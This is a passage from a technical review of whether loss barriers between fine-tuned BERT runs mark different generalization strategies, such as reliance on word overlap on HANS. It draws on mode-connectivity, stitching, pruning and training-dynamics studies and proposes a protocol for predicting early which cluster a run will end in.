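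Finally, all the MNLI, QQP and CoLA runs started from the same pretrained BERT. Testing three tasks shows that the clusters aren't limited to one dataset, but not that they would appear with another pretrained model, and Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among RoBERTa runs. More runs from the same checkpoint can't answer this question. A better design would fine-tune several copies of BERT pretrained with different seeds, such as the public MultiBERTs that Kwok and colleagues used, and test within each copy whether the clusters predict HANS-LO. With ten copies and 40 runs of each, measuring the gaps would take about 180 GPU-hours at the original rate, plus the fine-tuning.

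## Checking whether a barrier marks a different computation

We might infer from a loss barrier between two models that they work differently, and from the absence of one that they work in the same way. Either inference could be valid without the other. For example, a barrier could be a reliable sign of a difference even if many pairs of models that work differently have no barrier between them.

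Neither inference holds for all networks. The two-weight network described earlier has a barrier between two weight settings that compute the same function. Two models can also compute different functions with no barrier between them. Suppose every training example consists of two equal numbers and the task is to output that number. Model A outputs the first number and model B the second. Their average outputs the mean of the two numbers, which is also correct, so there is no barrier. But given 3 and 7, A outputs 3 and B outputs 7. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how far the inferences hold for trained networks.

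### Image classifiers with planted cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on datasets with planted shortcuts. To CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they added a 3 × 3 pixel box whose position depended on the class. In CIFAR-100, the box's color and position together identified the class. In a third dataset, Dominoes, they attached a picture of clothing to each photograph and always paired the same kind of clothing with the same class.

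Because the researchers added the cue, a box, to the images themselves, they could change it without changing the photograph. They tested each network on images with the cue, without it, with a random cue, and with the correct cue on a random photograph. A network that relies only on the cue does well when the correct cue is on a random photograph and badly when the cue is random.

Their definition of a mechanism generalizes this test. It assumes that independent factors, such as the object and the box, produce each image. A model is invariant to a factor if changing that factor at random doesn't raise the model's loss.

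```
I(A) = the set of factors to which model A is invariant

A and B are mechanistically similar if I(A) = I(B)
```

"Mechanism" here refers to the parts of an input that affect a model's answers, not to the network's internal workings. Two networks that detect the box with entirely different neurons count as similar. A network that predicts the class the box indicates also counts as similar to one that systematically avoids that class, as long as they agree on every other factor.

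The definition is hard to apply to sentences. Moving a box leaves the object unchanged, but swapping a sentence's subject and object usually changes the correct label. The BERT siblings also differ in how much they rely on word overlap, but the definition allows only a yes or a no. Lubana and colleagues point out that the BERT study did not intervene on the inputs in this way, but they treat its results, which come from another kind of data, as support for their own.

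#### Evidence that barriers accompany different mechanisms

In one experiment, researchers compared networks trained with cues to networks trained without them. They found a barrier on the straight line between the two, even after reordering the neurons to match. This is weak evidence because every pair combined a network that used the cue with one that didn't. Kiss and colleagues found large barriers even between image networks of standard width trained separately on the same data, so the barriers here may be unrelated to the cue.

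A second experiment avoids this problem because both networks share a starting point. The researchers trained a network on images with cues, fine-tuned it on images without them, and compared the versions before and after fine-tuning. With a small or medium learning rate, there was generally no barrier and the network kept using the cue. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network became invariant to the cue. When the cue had predicted the label perfectly in the original training, even a small learning rate produced a barrier, because the network had learned nothing about the photographs themselves and had to learn a new mechanism to fit the new data.

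Lubana and colleagues then deliberately created barriers. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two terms to the usual loss. The barrier term raises the loss along the line back to the original network, mostly near the middle. The invariance term makes the network's internal features for a class similar whether or not the cue is present. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning on 2,500 images without cues, for networks that had seen the box on 70 percent of their original training images.

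| Fine-tuning method | No cue (%) | Correct cue (%) | Random cue (%) | Correct cue, random photograph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 74.9 | 98.8 | 16.3 | 91.1 |
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| With the barrier term only | 72.9 | 65.2 | 71.3 | 8.3 |
| With both terms | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still classified most images by the box. Adding only the barrier term nearly eliminated its reliance on the box. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers produced the barrier and then observed the change in behavior.

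A barrier did not guarantee a better mechanism, though. In the same Dominoes experiment, the network trained with only the barrier term scored 74.6 percent without the cue but 28.2 percent with the correct cue, because it had learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated.

### What the theorem proves

The abstract of *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* presents it as an established result that a barrier between two models implies they use different mechanisms. In the body of the paper this is a conjecture, and the theorem offered in its support concerns the converse, that different mechanisms imply a barrier.

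| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| If no symmetry of the network can remove a barrier, the two models have different mechanisms | Conjectured, with experimental support |
| If two models use cues of different complexity, there is a barrier even after reordering neurons | Argued mathematically for a small network |
| A path of low loss, possibly curved, joins two good models even if their mechanisms differ | Derived from earlier theorems about sufficiently large networks |

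The argument for the second claim is short. In simplified form:

1. The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's answer is the average of these outputs. Models A and B both fit every training example exactly.
2. Suppose that on some example a neuron's weighted sum is 2 in A and −2 in B. The neuron then outputs 2 in A and 0 in B. Halfway between the models the sum is 0, so the output is 0 rather than the average of 1. Any neuron that is active in one model and inactive in the other falls short like this, and no neuron ever exceeds the average.
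3. A single such neuron therefore makes the mixture's answer too low, which raises the loss. To avoid a barrier, every neuron must be active on the same examples in both models.
4. The complexity of a cue is roughly the number of times the correct label alternates as the cue's value increases. Models that use cues of different complexity activate their neurons on different shares of the examples, so no reordering can make the neurons match.

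Step 3 works because every neuron counts positively toward the answer. In most networks some neurons count negatively, so the shortfalls can cancel. Step 4 is less rigorous than the rest. It gives each neuron an activation probability of 1/(2K), where K is the complexity, but that probability is undefined for the simplest cues, which have K = 0.

If different mechanisms always produce a barrier, then two models with no barrier between them must share a mechanism. The theorem supports this inference, but only in a very small network and for cues of different complexity. Proving the conjecture would require showing that models with the same mechanism always connect. Lubana and colleagues found that two models using the same complex cue in the small network did connect once their neurons had been reordered.

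The researchers acknowledge that models using different cues of equal complexity might connect, as the two models in the number example do. They consider this unlikely in practice because training tends to pick up all equally simple cues together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, also warns that the absence of a barrier does not guarantee that two models share a mechanism.

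The conjecture covers only barriers that no symmetry can remove. Lubana and colleagues tested reordering and argued that other symmetries hardly matter, because training rarely reaches the equivalent networks they produce. For example, the usual penalty on large weights discourages networks with one layer scaled up and the next scaled down. By contrast, training is as likely to start from a reordered network as from the original.

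That argument looks weaker for transformers. Kiss and colleagues credit Theus and colleagues with first demonstrating linear mode connectivity in transformers, a result that relied on rotations as well as reordering. Tests on the BERT siblings have covered only reordering, so even if the conjecture is true, we can't yet use it to tell what the barriers between them mean.

### Joining the layers of BERT siblings

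Averaging two models changes every layer at once, so it can't show where in the network they differ. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues instead used stitching, which runs an input through the first layers of one model and the remaining layers of another. They took the ten best and ten worst MNLI siblings on HANS-LO, which gave 90 pairs from the same group and 100 from different groups. They then measured the stitched models' accuracy on ordinary MNLI data.

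Joining two models at an early layer barely reduced accuracy, whichever groups they came from. When the first model supplied more than about 75 percent of the layers, or nine of BERT's twelve, joining models from different groups reduced accuracy significantly, while joining models from the same group still barely reduced it. The classifiers' random starting values can't explain the difference, because they also vary within each group.

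The two groups therefore seem to build interchangeable features through most of the network and diverge near the end. Stitching does not average weights, so it supports the view that the barrier reflects a real difference between the models. But the groups consist of the models with the highest and lowest HANS-LO accuracy rather than members of the two clusters, and Brown and colleagues did not try to recover the clusters from stitching results. Measuring the joined models' HANS-LO accuracy would show more directly whether the last layers determine which heuristic a model follows.

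Symmetries can also make stitching fail between two models that compute the same thing. This would happen if one model's late features were a rotated version of the other's and its last layers reversed the rotation. For other models in the same study, the researchers trained a small linear layer to translate between the two halves. Doing the same for the BERT siblings would solve the problem.

Their other measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is unaffected by rotation. It compares the features that two models, f and g, produce for the same inputs:

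```
CKA = ‖A_fg‖² / (‖A_ff‖ × ‖A_gg‖)
```

A_fg is the matrix of covariances between the features of f and those of g, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Features that differ only by a rotation or a change of scale have a CKA of 1, and lower values mean less similar features.

The paper states that in the late layers CKA is significantly higher between the groups than within them. By the paper's definition, this would mean that heuristic models resemble generalizing models more than they resemble each other. That contradicts both the stitching result and the researchers' conclusion that the two measures agree. The sentence is probably reversed, or refers to a measure of difference such as 1 − CKA. Stitching is the stronger evidence until someone recomputes the CKA values, which anyone can do because the models are public.

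### A shared core inside one BERT

A difference in the last layers could mean that the two groups run different programs, one that matches words and one that parses sentences, or that they run much the same program with an extra stage in one group.

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked for competing computations inside a single BERT fine-tuned on MNLI. This model correctly classified 86.7 percent of the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, compared with 66 percent for the best of the 100 sibling models, because its out-of-domain accuracy kept rising long after its in-domain accuracy had leveled off.

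They pruned some of the model's 144 attention heads by replacing each pruned head's output with its average over the training data. An optimization procedure chose which heads to keep so that the remaining subnetwork gave nearly the same answers as the full model on MNLI. The procedure could also remove the feed-forward layers between the attention layers, but it never did. They kept the weights fixed and repeated the procedure with 12 random seeds.

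At 50 percent sparsity, the 12 subnetworks all came within about three points of the full model on MNLI but differed widely on HANS. On pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran", their accuracy ranged from 4.1 to 50.2 percent. The full model scored 33.0 percent, so pruning sometimes improved accuracy. The subnetwork that scored 50.2 percent got 19.5 percent of the subject-object swaps right, while another scored 18.0 percent on the "if" pairs and 41.4 percent on the swaps. The two BERT clusters show a similar contrast, with one better on lexical overlap and the other on the constituent heuristic. A single set of weights can evidently contain subnetworks with either pattern.

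At 70 percent sparsity, the subnetworks still scored 74 to 76 percent on MNLI but followed the heuristics almost completely.

#### Testing for rival programs

Research on "grokking" suggested how rival programs might work. In grokking, a small network first memorizes its training data and much later, often abruptly, starts to generalize. One explanation is that a large memorizing subnetwork competes with a smaller generalizing one, which eventually dominates. If the same were true of BERT, the subnetworks that generalize should share few parts with those that don't, and the number of parts needed to match the full model should fall when generalization begins.

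Bhaskar and colleagues found that nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork at both levels of pruning. If the procedure had picked heads at random, the 12 sparser subnetworks would have shared 0.00008 heads on average. The same nine appeared in subnetworks taken from the model just before it began to generalize. As generalization improved, the number of parts needed to match the full model on HANS rose steeply, while the number needed on MNLI stayed about the same.

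Four of the nine heads mostly connect words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis. Several others attend to the previous word, the next word or the marker that separates the sentences. The researchers called the nine heads the heuristic core.

If these heads belonged to a program that competed with a syntactic one, removing them should improve performance on HANS. The table shows the effect of removing some of them from the full model.

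| Heads removed | MNLI (%) | Subject-object swap (%) | Preposition (%) | Clause after "if" (%) | Clause after a verb (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
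| All three of these | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Removing three heads eliminated nearly all of the model's success on subject-object swaps but lowered its MNLI score by only 2.9 points. The natural explanation is that other heads use the output of these three to determine who did what to whom. A model must match the two mentions of "the doctor" before it can detect that the doctor's role has changed between two sentences. If so, sensitivity to syntax builds on overlap detection rather than replacing it.

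Bhaskar and colleagues add that removing the three heads together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. This is true of the two lexical overlap constructions, although the margin is small (83.1 points against 75.8 on the swaps). On the two constituent constructions, removing all three did less damage than the sum. Not all nine heads help with generalization, since removing head 10 in layer 10 raised accuracy on the "if" pairs from 33.0 to 41.1 percent.

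The last row of the table also counts against the idea that these heads implement the heuristic. A score of 3.6 percent means the damaged model answered "entailment" to nearly all the swapped pairs. If the three heads had been its only way of detecting overlap, removing them should have weakened the heuristic too. Other parts of the model may also detect overlap, or the model may answer "entailment" whenever it finds no sign of a mismatch. The experiment shows that generalization depends on these heads, but it doesn't show that the heuristic depends on them.

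On QQP, eight heads appeared in every subnetwork, and five of them were also in the MNLI core. Removing head 0 in layer 4 again did the most damage, cutting accuracy on PAWS-QQP pairs that are not paraphrases from 14.8 to 3.3 percent. The overlap suggests that these heads had already learned to match repeated words during pretraining. The researchers found broadly similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but cautioned that models with seven billion or more weights might generalize differently.

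#### What "strategy" can mean

Juneja and colleagues describe the clusters as different generalization strategies. The stitching and pruning results are consistent with siblings sharing the early computation that matches words and differing in how their later layers use it. On this reading, "strategy" refers to which cues determine a model's answers, so two models can differ in strategy while sharing most of their computation.

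The two studies together don't quite amount to a demonstration, because Bhaskar and colleagues pruned a model of their own rather than the 100 siblings. Pruning several siblings from each cluster would show whether they share the same core. It would also be unclear why mixing heuristic and generalizing runs raises the loss if the heuristic runs merely lacked an extra stage. The barrier suggests that the late layers of the two groups have changed in conflicting ways.

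A shared cluster is even weaker evidence of shared behavior, given how widely HANS-LO scores vary within the larger MNLI cluster.

### Curved paths and the meaning of "basin"

The loss barrier between the two groups lies on the straight line between them, and a curved path can avoid it. To find such a path, researchers fix one model from each group as endpoints and place a few adjustable models between them. They repeatedly pick random points on the path and move the adjustable models to lower the loss there. Juneja and colleagues used this method to find a curved path between a heuristic run and a generalizing run. It took about 720 training steps of 128 examples each, less than a quarter of one pass through MNLI.

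Lubana and colleagues found something similar to the peaks in HANS-LO loss along that path in their planted-cue experiments, which used curves with a single adjustable model. Loss along the curves stayed low on the data used to find them, but not on images with altered cues. Keeping loss low on ordinary data therefore does little to restrict the mechanism.

The path between the BERT runs consists of straight segments joined at bends. Each bend is a model, and the loss stays nearly level between one bend and the next, even though a straight line between the two ends crosses a barrier. If such in-between models were common among the siblings, the clusters would merge into a chain. The clusters therefore describe where fine-tuning tends to end up, and the low-loss region as a whole need not be disconnected.

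It is less certain whether all pairs of good models have such a path. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* objected that part of the earlier work behind the general claim assumes there is only one solution up to reordering. The commenter concluded that another of the cited proofs holds only if some layer has two neurons for every training example. For MNLI that would be about 785,000 neurons, whereas BERT's widest hidden layers have 3,072. The path found between the two BERT runs is therefore better evidence for BERT than the theorem.

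The post argues against picturing the loss surface as a set of basins with one algorithm each. Its example is a small network that learned modular addition, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Most of the network's early improvement came from memorizing answers, but researchers who analyzed its internals found that the parts of a general method had begun to form almost from the start, long before they had much effect on the answers. The network was therefore developing two algorithms at once while it appeared to be descending into a single basin.

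A commenter replied that the studies by Juneja and Lubana support the opposite view, since in both, models share a basin only if they generalize alike. Another answered that those studies tested only straight paths between models, and that curved paths do connect models with different mechanisms. Both commenters describe the experiments broadly correctly, but the first overstates how alike connected models are, since generalization varies within the larger MNLI cluster.

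A third position in the thread was that a basin contains only one algorithm by definition. On this view, a network enters a new basin whenever it develops a new internal mechanism, and the modular addition network passes through dozens. Barrier measurements can't identify basins in this sense, because the loss can stay level along the line between two models that differ in some small mechanism.

The post's author was unsure whether the finding extends to large language models, which have far less spare capacity relative to their data. If it extends to BERT, a run that follows the overlap heuristic might already contain partly formed mechanisms for using syntax. Neither its HANS-LO score nor its barriers with other runs would reveal them. Pruning such runs at several points during fine-tuning could show whether heads that support syntax are forming before they affect the model's answers.

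## Detecting early which cluster a run will end in

All the barriers described so far lie between finished runs. If barriers also appeared partway through fine-tuning, a developer could stop a run that was heading for the heuristic cluster and start another with a new seed. A QQP run takes about five GPU-hours, so stopping one after a fifth of its training would save four. This only works if, from early in the run, further ordinary training no longer changes the cluster or the heuristic it ends with.

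### Tracking QQP runs at three stages

Juneja and colleagues asked whether heuristic models just need more training. They measured the convexity gaps among the 100 QQP runs at three stages of fine-tuning to track each run's position between the clusters. Runs near the center of either cluster moved closer to that center, while some heuristic runs near the boundary drifted toward the larger cluster. They concluded that the clusters are separate low-loss regions that can trap a run, and that one can detect early in training whether the final model will follow a particular heuristic.

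The experiment is better evidence for trapping than for early detection. It shows that most runs keep their cluster from one stage to the next, but a run's early cluster could still be a poor predictor of its final one. If a run had a 90 percent chance of keeping its cluster at each of six stages, it would have only a 53 percent chance of never leaving. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which follows a language model through 85 checkpoints (saved copies of its weights), first checks whether an early pattern of behavior persists between checkpoints, then separately tests whether that pattern predicts the final model's behavior.

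The training schedule also makes late changes of cluster unlikely. Google's BERT program raises the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, over the first 10 percent of training and then lowers it steadily to zero. (The paper says that weight decay follows this schedule, which is probably a slip.) Under this schedule, the last of the three epochs contributes only about 12 percent of the summed learning rate. A run that stayed in its cluster through that epoch may have done so only because its weight updates were too small to move it out.

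Measurement noise could explain some of the drift near the boundary. A run that looks slightly heuristic at one stage because of measurement error will tend to look more typical at the next, and the typical QQP run belongs to the larger cluster. Noise is less likely to explain why central runs move closer to their centers.

QQP is also a poor task for studying commitment to a heuristic, because its final clusters differ so little on PAWS-QQP. The same experiment on MNLI would show more clearly whether a run that keeps its cluster also keeps its heuristic. Juneja and colleagues did not fix a prediction rule early in training and test it on new runs. They leave early detection to future work, writing in their discussion only that final heuristics "may be predicted early".

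### Longer training and reliance on word overlap

Other studies suggest that three epochs may be too few to tell which heuristic a run will settle on. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT of the same size for 20 epochs with five seeds. Accuracy on MNLI and QQP leveled off after about three epochs, but accuracy on HANS and PAWS-QQP kept rising until about the tenth. The MNLI models averaged 75.8 percent on the lexical overlap part of HANS, counting both the pairs that follow the heuristic and those that violate it. The 100 three-epoch MNLI runs averaged about 62 percent on the same measure.

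Tu and colleagues' explanation is that models learn the exceptions last. They found 727 MNLI training pairs in which the premise contains every hypothesis word but the label isn't entailment, and 247 similar exceptions in QQP. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261 in MNLI, probably because they matched words more strictly.) For MNLI exceptions with at least 80 percent overlap, training loss took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, much longer than the average loss over the whole training set took.

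They then tested this by removing non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those with the highest overlap. HANS accuracy fell as they removed more, and for most pretrained models it eventually came close to random guessing. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop. The improvement on HANS thus depends on a small set of training examples, and a standard fine-tuning run uses each of them only three times.

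Bandel and colleagues compared models after one epoch and after six. They ran each model six times with different seeds and learning rates, and reported medians. The last column below averages the two HANS-LO columns, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50.

| Model | Epochs | MNLI (%) | HANS-LO, heuristic right (%) | HANS-LO, heuristic wrong (%) | Average of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
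| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59.4 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 |

Bandel and colleagues conclude that models adopt the overlap heuristic early in training and abandon it later, and that larger models depend on it less. Their results for BERT-large and RoBERTa support this. BERT-base's accuracy on violating pairs, however, rose by 40 points while its accuracy on the other pairs fell by 35, so after six epochs it mostly just answered "entailment" less often. The drop in their HEUR score from 93.7 to 18.5 makes this look like a large improvement. Tu and colleagues' BERT-base models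 did learn to distinguish the two kinds of pair, perhaps because they trained for longer.

Bandel and colleagues suspect that size matters because larger models are already better at learning from rare examples when fine-tuning begins. They measured pretrained models' perplexity on 3,000 unseen sentences; perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa had 15 to 33 percent lower perplexity than the base versions on improbable sentences, but only 4 to 8 percent lower on probable ones.

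### Whether longer training contradicts trapping

Rising HANS scores would contradict trapping if heuristic runs crossed into the other cluster, but neither study measured barriers. All the runs could also improve within their own clusters, since HANS-LO accuracy varies widely within the larger MNLI cluster, and averaging the weights of two heuristic runs gives models with lower HANS-LO loss.

The studies could easily have missed a minority of runs that get stuck. If 12 percent of runs get stuck, a sample of five runs will include none of them 53 percent of the time. A median over six runs would hardly change if one never improved.

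The learning rate schedules also differ. If the rate falls linearly to zero, a run planned for 20 epochs still has 85 percent of its peak rate after three epochs, while a run planned for three has reached zero and its weights no longer change. The longer run might leave a region where the shorter one would stay, so heuristic runs may be "trapped" under the standard recipe but not under a longer one.

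To test directly whether the heuristic cluster is only a stage of training, one could continue the 12 heuristic MNLI runs for another ten epochs, with the learning rate raised again, and record their HANS-LO accuracy and their gaps to the original 100 runs. If HANS-LO accuracy improved while the gaps to the generalizing runs stayed high, the runs would have learned more without changing cluster. If those gaps also disappeared, the cluster would have been a stage of training.

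### Copying a run and disturbing one copy

Kwok and colleagues developed a more controlled way of finding when a run's destination becomes fixed. Frankle's instability analysis gives two copies of a network different random data orders from the split onward. Kwok and colleagues disturb one copy once and keep everything else identical:

1. Train a network up to step t and copy it.
2. Add a small change to the weights of one copy. The change is either a gradient computed on one random batch of training examples or random noise spread over all the layers. Its size, σ, is a fraction of the network's size at random initialization, so σ = 0.01 means a change of about 1 percent.
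3. Train both copies to the end with the same examples in the same order, and with arithmetic that gives identical results every time.
4. Measure the barrier between the finished copies on the training data, at 11 points along the line.

Without the disturbance, the copies end up identical, so any barrier between them must come from it. The method should understate how far ordinary siblings diverge, because siblings receive different examples at every step. In a ResNet-20 image network, copies trained with different data orders did have barriers at least as high as those caused by the disturbance.

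When they trained that network from random weights, changing one weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier. The same change half a percent of the way through training had much less effect. By the halfway point, only changes of about 10 percent produced any barrier.

#### BERT and OLMo

For BERT, Kwok and colleagues used two of the MultiBERTs, copies of BERT that Google pretrained with different seeds. They fine-tuned checkpoints of each from three points in pretraining (20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps) on five tasks, including CoLA and QNLI, for 500 to about 2,500 steps. Disturbances earlier in fine-tuning consistently led to higher barriers. This fits the idea that where a run ends up becomes more settled as fine-tuning goes on, although the change was gradual, with no clear point at which the outcome became fixed.

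More pretraining did not reliably make fine-tuning more stable. On QNLI and on RTE, the small entailment dataset, the checkpoint with the most pretraining produced the highest barriers. The table gives test accuracy for one of the two MultiBERTs. Both tasks have two labels.

| Pretraining steps | QNLI before fine-tuning (%) | QNLI after (%) | RTE before fine-tuning (%) | RTE after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
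| 20,000 | 54 | 84 | 53 | 64 |
| 200,000 | 52 | 89 | 53 | 64 |
| 2,000,000 | 44 | 91 | 47 | 66 |

Kwok and colleagues suggest that the last checkpoint may have overfitted its pretraining data and become brittle, citing its lower accuracy before fine-tuning. That is weak evidence, because the classifier on top of BERT still has random weights at that point, and all of these scores are close to guessing. Although the last checkpoint is less stable, it is the most accurate on both tasks after fine-tuning.

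OLMo-1B showed a similar pattern. The researchers took checkpoints at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining and fine-tuned each for 5,000 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Earlier disturbances and longer pretraining both led to higher barriers. An image transformer with extra training on labelled photographs had barriers about ten times as high as the same model without it. By contrast, small image networks with long pretraining had almost no barriers.

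#### Consequences for early measurement

These experiments measure barriers only after training has finished. In the ResNet-20 experiments, the barrier between two copies was negligible at the moment of the disturbance and grew as training continued. Two siblings compared early in fine-tuning may therefore show no barrier even if they will end up in different clusters. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) likewise reports that barriers between fine-tuned language models increased with training time. Its models used LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to a small set of added weights. Barriers stayed below 0.35 even at five times the reference duration, which the paper takes as a sign that the models remained in one basin. But BERT siblings formed separate clusters even though their largest barriers were about 0.16 on MNLI and 0.35 on QQP, so a barrier can be called small only in comparison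 with others on the same task.

Distance between weights tracked barrier height only weakly in the BERT experiments, so it is no substitute for early barriers either. On QNLI and MRPC, barriers were higher between copies whose final-layer features differed more, so the copies seem to differ in more than their weights. The study used no diagnostic sets, so it can't show whether copies with a barrier between them follow different heuristics.

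### Confinement on a level path

A run can also be unable to reach another solution when no loss barrier stands in the way. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain this by the noise that comes from training on small random batches. Imagine a valley with a perfectly level floor whose walls are steeper in some places than in others:

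```
loss(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

y = position along the valley
x = distance from the middle of the floor
g(y) = steepness of the walls at y
```

The loss is zero all along the line x = 0, so nothing on the floor itself favors one position over another. Noise changes this in three steps:

1. Random updates keep knocking the model off the floor. At a fixed y, the average of x² is T/g(y), where T is the strength of the noise.
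2. Away from the floor, the loss falls in the direction where the walls are gentler. Its slope along the valley is ½ g′(y) x², which averages T g′(y) / (2g(y)).
3. The model therefore drifts toward gentler walls. In the long run, the time it spends near a position is proportional to 1/√g(y).

(The paper gives twice this slope because it leaves out the ½, which doesn't change the direction of the drift.)

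With one steep direction, walls four times as steep only halve the time spent in a place. But a network has many steep directions, and if n of them change together, the time is proportional to g(y) to the power −n/2. With 100 directions, walls that are 10 percent steeper cut the time by a factor of about 117. Di Carlo and colleagues call a stretch with such steeper walls an entropic barrier, a term based on the physics of heat, where random motion also makes roomier states more likely. A model could cross the barrier in principle, but it is extremely unlikely to.

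They looked for the effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. They found curved paths between pairs of trained networks along which the loss did not rise, but the curvature of the loss surface increased sharply away from both ends. They then started networks partway along a path and continued training, returning the weights to the nearest point on the path after every 15 updates. The networks moved back toward the nearer end, even where this slightly increased the loss. They returned faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, both of which increase the noise.

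Di Carlo and colleagues also repeated Frankle's experiment, using copies of an image network that shared their early training and then trained separately. The loss barrier between the copies shrank quickly as they shared more training, but a rise in curvature along the line between them persisted even with more shared training. Copies can therefore pass the test for linear mode connectivity while noise still keeps them apart.

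If the same happens in BERT, it would help explain why training doesn't move heuristic runs to a generalizing run along the level, curved path that Juneja and colleagues found between them. It would also mean that a small convexity gap early in training doesn't prove a run can still switch clusters. Nobody has measured this in language models, and the image results come from paths that particular algorithms found, which may not be typical. The noise also weakens as the learning rate falls, so near the end of a BERT run, small steps may do more than curvature to keep the run where it is.

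### A protocol for testing early diagnosis

The following test would show whether barriers can predict a run's final heuristic. It uses MNLI, where the clusters differ most in behavior.

1. Train 100 development runs with one fixed schedule. Save the weights after 5, 10, 20, 33 and 67 percent of training and at the end. Cluster the finished runs and measure their HANS-LO accuracy.
2. Pick five finished runs near the center of each cluster as references. Score every saved checkpoint by its average convexity gap to the heuristic references minus its average gap to the generalizing ones. A low score predicts a heuristic model.
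3. Use the other development runs to choose the earliest useful checkpoint and a cutoff for the score. Write both down and change nothing afterward.
4. Start 100 runs with new seeds, make the predictions at the chosen checkpoint, and only then look at how the runs finish.
5. Compare the predictions with final HANS-LO accuracy as well as final cluster. Predicting only the cluster would test barriers against more barriers.

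Overall accuracy would be a misleading score for the predictions. If 12 percent of runs are heuristic, predicting "generalizing" every time is right 88 percent of the time but finds none of the heuristic runs. A useful report would give the share of heuristic runs that the rule caught and the share of its warnings that were correct. Even with 100 new runs, only about 12 would be heuristic, and catching 9 of 12 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 43 to 95 percent.

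#### Comparison with an early diagnostic test

The most important alternative to measuring barriers is to run HANS-LO on the same checkpoint, which also takes less compute. Comparing one checkpoint with ten references requires evaluating 91 models (nine mixtures per reference and the checkpoint itself) on 512 examples each, or about 47,000 evaluations. Both halves of HANS-LO take 10,000, and HANS sentences are short. If early HANS-LO scores predict final ones as well as barriers do, there is no reason to measure barriers on this task.

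Early HANS-LO accuracy may not predict a run's final cluster well. In Bandel and colleagues' runs, BERT-base got only 3.6 percent of the pairs that violate the overlap heuristic right after one epoch, which leaves little room for runs to differ. The probability that a model assigns to "entailment" on these pairs could reveal differences before its answers change, so the comparison should also use this probability.

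Some evidence suggests that early behavior is informative. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small networks with different seeds and divided fine-tuning into short segments. The networks that would generalize well pulled ahead within the first few segments and stayed ahead. But Yang and Park grouped the networks by the best score each reached during fine-tuning, so they saw this separation in hindsight. When they tested 43 pretrained networks with ten fine-tuning seeds each, the pretraining seed accounted for about 74 percent of the variance in generalization. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network share that seed, so any prediction of how they will differ has to come from the kind of variation that made up the remaining quarter.

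The comparison should also include measures logged during training, since recording them takes almost no extra compute. *TuneAhead* (2026) predicts how well a full fine-tuning run will perform from a short trial run, using measures such as how fast the loss falls, how much it fluctuates and how far the weights move. These measures may not separate sibling runs, because those runs finish with almost the same in-domain accuracy.

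Barriers would be most useful on tasks that have no diagnostic set, because measuring them requires only the training data. Someone would still have to find out which cluster generalizes better, but examining a few reference runs closely is less work than testing every new run.

#### Measuring commitment directly

A prediction may fail because the rule is poor or because the run's outcome was not yet settled when the rule was applied. To distinguish the two, one can make eight copies of a checkpoint and finish training each with a different order of the remaining data. If all eight end as heuristic models, the outcome was probably settled by that checkpoint, and a good enough rule could have predicted it. If only four do, the outcome still depends on the order of the remaining data, and no rule that uses only the checkpoint can predict it much better than chance.

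Doing this for ten runs at three checkpoints would take 240 partial runs, which is more computing than the 100 new runs need, but it would show how early a run's final cluster can be predicted. Finishing some of the copies with a 20-epoch schedule would also show whether runs whose final cluster is already fixed under the standard recipe still end in that cluster when training lasts longer.

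## Where the clusters appear and where they do not

An early-warning test is only useful where sibling runs split into clusters, and some sets of siblings don't. Juneja and colleagues looked for clusters in five settings:

| Pretrained model and task | Training | Convexity gaps | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | Ordinary fine-tuning | Up to about 0.16 | Two (88 and 12 runs) |
| BERT, QQP | Ordinary fine-tuning | Up to about 0.35 | Two |
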